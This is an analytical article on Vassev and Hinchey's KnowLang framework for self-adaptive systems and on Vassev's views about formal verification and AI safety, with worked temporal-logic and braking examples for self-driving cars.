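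Probabilities affect two kinds of choice. One is the choice of a policy, which Hinchey and Vassev illustrate with a robot that carries items from A to B. The robot tries route one first because it is shorter. If it finds the route blocked, it returns to A and takes route two. The failure lowers the probability that links "loaded at A" to route one, and the success raises the probability for route two. If route one stays blocked, the robot eventually tries route two first. A message that route one is clear can make it try route one first again.

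The other choice is between actions within a policy. When a car meets heavy traffic, its policy assigns a probability of 0.7 to taking an alternative road and 0.3 to recalculating the roads before taking one. These numbers are the designer's first guess, and the car starts with the more probable action. If traffic stays heavy, the reasoner shifts probability towards recalculating.

Engineers can also leave the choice to an operator called GENERATE_NEXT_ACTIONS, the third option in the BepiColombo policy. The reasoner uses past experience to estimate which states each action is likely to produce, and gives each action a reward according to the system's goals. It then selects the sequence with the highest total reward, even if its first action is not the best one taken alone. It can combine only actions that programmers have already written.

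This is KnowLang's main advance on ASSL, since the system can change its preferences without anyone rewriting the policy. Hinchey and Vassev give no formula for updating the probabilities, so readers can't work out from the chapter how many blocked trips it would take before the robot changes its route.

This kind of learning suits a car better than a spacecraft. A car meets heavy traffic every week, and a wrong choice delays it by a few minutes. An orbiter may meet dangerous radiation only once, and a failed first attempt could disable it before it can learn from the mistake. Engineers would also have to verify the policy for every preference the spacecraft might later acquire, not just for the probabilities it had at launch.

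ASSL's tools generated a program from the specification, but KnowLang describes actions that programmers implement separately and link to the model. The reasoner can therefore make a sound choice and still call a faulty routine.

### How far KnowLang got

Vassev (2015) lists proof-of-concept uses of ARE and KnowLang on BepiColombo and all three ASCENS case studies. *Engineering requirements for autonomy features* applies ARE to the cloud case study, Science Clouds, which is the project's platform for running applications on a changing set of computers. Vassev and Hinchey (2015) modelled swarm robots in KnowLang, which they still described as "under development".

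The e-mobility model is the most detailed of the ASCENS examples in the 2023 chapter. Its main goals include arriving on time and having enough battery, and its self-* objectives include avoiding low-speed zones and reducing parking time. Parts of it are unfinished. For example, a journey's state for sufficient battery has only the comment "to specify" in place of the formula.

In *The Ensemble Development Life Cycle and Best Practises for Collective Autonomic Systems*, Hölzl, Koch and colleagues describe Lero's ARE as one of four complementary approaches to requirements within ASCENS. They illustrate requirements engineering for e-mobility with two of the others, SOTA and IRM. SOTA treats a system's changing circumstances as movement through a multidimensional space, and IRM breaks goals down into conditions that components must maintain.

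A table in the ASCENS project's brochure also suggests that the case studies did not depend on the KnowLang Reasoner. The table shows which tools the partners used at each stage of the case studies, and it lists KnowLang policies under modelling and programming. For awareness and self-adaptation at runtime, which the reasoner was meant to handle, it lists other tools, such as Iliad, a learning and reasoning system from Munich. Lero may well have had a working prototype, since it describes elsewhere in the brochure an awareness mechanism that it had developed as part of the reasoner.

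KnowLang remained part of Vassev's work after the project ended, and it is a keyword of Vassev's 2018 paper on modelling self-adaptation. The 2023 chapter sets out the language in 58 formal definitions but reports no measurements of a robot or car running the reasoner. Hinchey and Vassev leave to future work the full implementation of the framework, more work on the reasoner, and a test bed for verifying KnowLang models.

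## Vassev's views on formal verification and safe AI

Vassev gave his views on AI safety in his 30 January 2014 interview with Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser began by citing the 2012 article on NASA's swarms, which claims that software developed with formal methods tends to be more reliable. He then described two cultures among AI researchers. One builds a working system and tries to make it safe near the end, while the other designs for safety from the start.

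Vassev leaned towards designing for safety from the start but thought both approaches had a place, depending on how much safety matters in the system. He argued that an AI can detect and respond to hazards only through functions its designers have built. For example, a car with no brake pressure sensor can't slow down in time when its brakes are failing, however well it reasons.

Vassev thought of AI as knowledge that engineers transfer to a machine, and he compared the representation of that knowledge to a formal specification of the machine's "brain". This describes KnowLang well, since an engineer can read every state and rule in it, but it describes neural networks poorly because their behaviour comes from huge numbers of learned values rather than written rules.

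He also said that both cultures tend to favour formal methods, which understates their differences. Joseph Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, sees a sharp break between how self-driving cars are developed and the practice of the aerospace and rail industries. According to SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems*, he says the makers of these cars have not followed "safety by design" and rely on black-box machine learning instead.

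### From hazards to requirements

Vassev described four stages for deriving safety requirements. He gave them in general terms, but a car with failing brakes can illustrate them:

1. Hazard identification: engineers list the conditions that may lead to an accident, such as driving with weak brakes.
2. Hazard analysis: they trace how the system could get from a safe state to the accident, for example through a slow leak of brake fluid.
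3. Identifying safety capabilities: they work out what the system must be able to do to reach its goals safely. Here, it must measure brake pressure.
4. Requirements derivation: they write requirements that prevent the hazard or limit the harm. The car might refuse to start a journey when the pressure is low.

The requirements take effect through self-* objectives, as in ARE. The weak point is the first stage, listing hazards, because an unlisted hazard never gets a requirement. The ARE case study, for example, did not list BepiColombo's software fault.

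Vassev did not expect formal methods to replace testing. Engineers can make mistakes when they turn a need into a formula, or a formula into code. In his view, formal methods help by exposing flaws before anyone writes the program, by improving the requirements, and by giving tools a formal specification from which to generate tests, as he had planned for ASSL. In a doctoral thesis, Aniculaesei adds that verification at design time can use only the information engineers have then, so systems also need checks against unexpected events during operation.

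Muehlhauser asked how much extra confidence formal methods provide, for example whether they might raise a space probe's chance of success from 70% to 90%. Vassev replied that 100% safety was impossible but that his intuition was "up to 99%". He had no measurement to support this figure, and he gave no figure for a system built without formal methods, so his reply doesn't show how much confidence they add.

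It is also unclear what the 99% refers to. A 99% chance of success would be excellent for a single space mission. If 99% were the chance of finishing a car journey without an accident, a car making two journeys a day would have about seven accidents a year.

### The self-driving car

Muehlhauser then asked which provable requirements would make people more confident that a self-driving car would never injure a pedestrian, while still letting it drive normally. Vassev proposed listing all the critical situations in which the car comes close to pedestrians, formalising each as states of the car and its surroundings, and specifying how the car should behave in it. For example, a car with everything working slows to 20 mph when it passes a school. In snow or poor visibility, it slows down and turns on its lights and wipers. If the brakes malfunction near pedestrians, it turns off the engine.

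Engineers could write the school rule in temporal logic as

□((*nearSchool* ∨ *childDetected*) → *speed* ≤ 20)

Here □ means "always", ∨ means "or", and → means "if the left side is true, so is the right". A proof would show that the car obeys the rule in every situation the model allows. As written, the rule is too strict, because a car doing 30 mph breaks it as soon as a child comes into view, so engineers would have to allow time for braking.

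A more serious problem is that *childDetected* is true only when the sensors report a child. If they miss a child behind a parked van, and there is no school nearby, the car can pass at 40 mph without breaking the rule. Engineers could write *childNearby* instead, which is closer to what they mean. The proof would then need the extra premise *childNearby* → *childDetected*, which is a claim about cameras, light and obstructions and needs evidence from outside the logic. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue more generally in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that verification requires models of the system, its environment and the desired property, and that even building these is difficult.

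Obeying the speed limit also doesn't guarantee that the car can stop in time. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 20 mph, it travels about 4.5 metres before braking and 5.7 metres while braking, or roughly 10 metres in total. If a child steps out five metres ahead, the car hits the child without breaking the rule. A car that never moves also obeys the rule, so engineers would need a liveness property, such as eventually reaching the destination, to cover normal driving.

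A simpler flaw in Vassev's rule for failing brakes is that a car keeps rolling after its engine stops. Even if a verifier confirmed that the engine always stops when it should, the car could still hit someone.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids listing every situation by formalising what a car must do to avoid causing an accident. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the proof assumes that other road users follow the rules, that no pedestrian jumps out away from a crossing, and that the sensors are correct. RSS gives a more general guarantee than Vassev's list, but it still doesn't cover the child behind the van.

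Companies still build on explicit rules of the kind Vassev described. IT Brief UK reports on software that translates traffic laws into machine-readable instructions and checks a vehicle's behaviour against them in simulation and in operation.

### What is hard to formalise

Vassev thought engineers could formalise any property that they can measure, quantify or describe as a function. He counted liveness properties among the difficult cases and treated them as a kind of uncertainty. But temporal logic can state liveness directly. The property from his own Voyager model is

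□(*pictureTaken* → ◇*messageSent*)

where ◇ means "eventually". Checking this may take a lot of computing, but writing it down is easy.

His other example, soft goals, is much better, because there may be no single state that counts as success. Probabilistic temporal logics, which existed long before 2014, can deal with some of these goals. For example, "usually arrive on time" could become a requirement that the car reach its destination within 30 minutes with at least 95% probability. Someone still has to choose the 95% and estimate how traffic behaves.

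Vassev also mentioned fuzzy logic, which measures how true a statement is rather than how likely it is to be true. He considered the tools for verifying fuzzy controllers inefficient because of state explosion.

Vassev said that researchers could not yet formalise ethics, feelings or principles that differ between cultures, and that they had no way to express emotional bias as a meaningful system state. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) suggests a partial way round this. It replaces a moral idea, responsibility for a crash, with rules about how vehicles move. These rules can be checked, but people may disagree with how they assign blame.

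### Deductive and probabilistic guarantees

A deductive guarantee is a complete proof that a property follows from stated premises. With a probabilistic guarantee, engineers accept some uncertainty and calculate how likely the property is to hold. They might start with a prior estimate of how often a sensor fails and use Bayesian methods to revise it as data arrive. Vassev said deductive guarantees were possible only for simple safety properties, because the search for a complete proof often never ends. He thought probabilistic guarantees gave less confidence but could handle more complex properties.

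This is too pessimistic about deductive proof. It is based on the fact that first-order logic is only semi-decidable. A program can eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but it may run forever on one that isn't valid, so no program can settle every case. People can still prove a particular complicated property with a computer's help.

They had already done so with seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant that Vassev mentioned in the interview. Later proofs covered security properties that are also complex, including limits on how information can pass between programs.

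The seL4 project does support Vassev's point about automation, since people guided the proof and it took about 20 person-years. A kernel is also easier to verify than a car, because its specification doesn't have to describe a street. Even so, researchers have applied deductive methods to vehicles. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer review formal methods for self-driving cars and drones, including work that combines proofs with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They consider it intractable to establish the safety of such systems through testing alone.

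Vassev's second reason was that a proof about the car might fail because some premises could refute a conclusion that follows from others. This is wrong for the classical logic he was discussing, in which adding premises never cancels a conclusion. If one rule limits the car to 20 mph near a school and another requires 30 mph to keep up with traffic, the two contradict each other there. A prover can derive anything from contradictory premises, including that the car is safe, so engineers would still get a proof, but it would be worthless.

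### Verifying the parts separately

Vassev proposed using guarantees from both proofs and tests in compositional verification, where engineers verify properties separately and then combine the results. If they prove that a car's software brakes for every child it detects, and tests indicate that the detector misses one child in 10,000, the car should fail to brake for about one child in 10,000. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the tests of the detector. If snow makes both detection and braking worse, engineers also have to check how the parts interact.

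To combine the results, Vassev suggested global safety invariants, which are conditions that must remain true throughout operation. He named four kinds, covering goals, behaviour, interaction and resources, but did not define them or work through an example. He referred instead to a paper he had co-written for an aerospace conference in California. *Verification of adaptive systems* (Pullum, Cui and colleagues, 2012) argued that existing methods could not give a high level of assurance for adaptive systems, which behave nondeterministically and have extremely large state spaces. It proposed adding "stabilization science", simulations on high-performance computers and monitors that watch the system in operation.

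Vassev considered stabilization science neglected. It studies whether a system settles down after a disturbance, using linear equations that approximate the system near its normal operating point. For example, take a car of mass *m* with a constant driving force *F* and air resistance *cv*², where *v* is its speed:

*m* d*v*/d*t* = *F* − *cv*²

If the car's steady speed is *v*₀ and a gust changes it by a small amount *e*, the equation becomes approximately

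*m* d*e*/d*t* = −2*cv*₀*e*

The minus sign means the deviation shrinks, so the car returns to its steady speed. Vassev expected linear models of a system's components to have fairly small state spaces, which would make them easier to verify.

However, the approximation works only for small disturbances, and a brake failure is a large one. Self-adaptive systems also switch between modes of behaviour, which can make them unstable even if each mode is stable on its own. Vassev cited no adaptive system that engineers had verified in this way.

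Other researchers have also tried to verify self-adaptive systems in parts. In *Compositional Verification of Self-Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Borda, Pasquale and colleagues, one of whom had a post at Lero, propose a language, Adaptive CSP, for modelling such systems in modules. Like Vassev, they do so because of state explosion.

### Verification today and Vassev's later statements

Formal guarantees have since become a research programme within AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes verifying an AI system against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. Like Vassev's method for the car, this approach depends on people describing both the danger and the surroundings well enough.

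In 2014 Vassev called for fully automated deductive verification, based on decidable logics that include time and probability. AI systems now automate much of the work of writing proofs, though they don't keep to decidable logics. In a forum comment from about early 2025, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expected AI theorem proving and the automatic production of verified software to become powerful and widely available. By late 2026, AI systems had written proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, and the proof checker Lean had accepted them. Such systems could greatly reduce the labour behind a proof like seL4's, and engineers need not trust the AI, because the checker tests every step. They help much less with writing the right specification. Even if an AI proved the school rule in seconds, the rule would still omit the child whom the sensors miss. AI can help translate requirements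 into logic and look for missing cases, but people still have to decide whether the result is what they want.

Vassev returned to the subject in *Safe artificial intelligence and formal methods (position paper)* (Vassev, 2016), written for a formal methods conference in Corfu in October 2016. The paper starts with search engines that constantly learn to answer requests better. Vassev expects AI to grow more powerful and to go beyond its inventors' original intentions, and he presents formal methods as a way to make it safer and more reliable. His concern here is broader than in the interview, where he discussed faulty brakes and school zones.

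Vassev seems not to have commented publicly on AI safety since his short papers of 2017 and 2018 on autonomous vehicles and trust. The 2023 chapter on KnowLang does not discuss the subject. In it, Hinchey and Vassev argue that engineers should model uncertainty during development, because a system that ignores it may be too rigid for its purpose. They also describe robotic intelligence as excelling mainly at formal logic. That description was already out of date in 2023, when the most capable AI systems learned from data.
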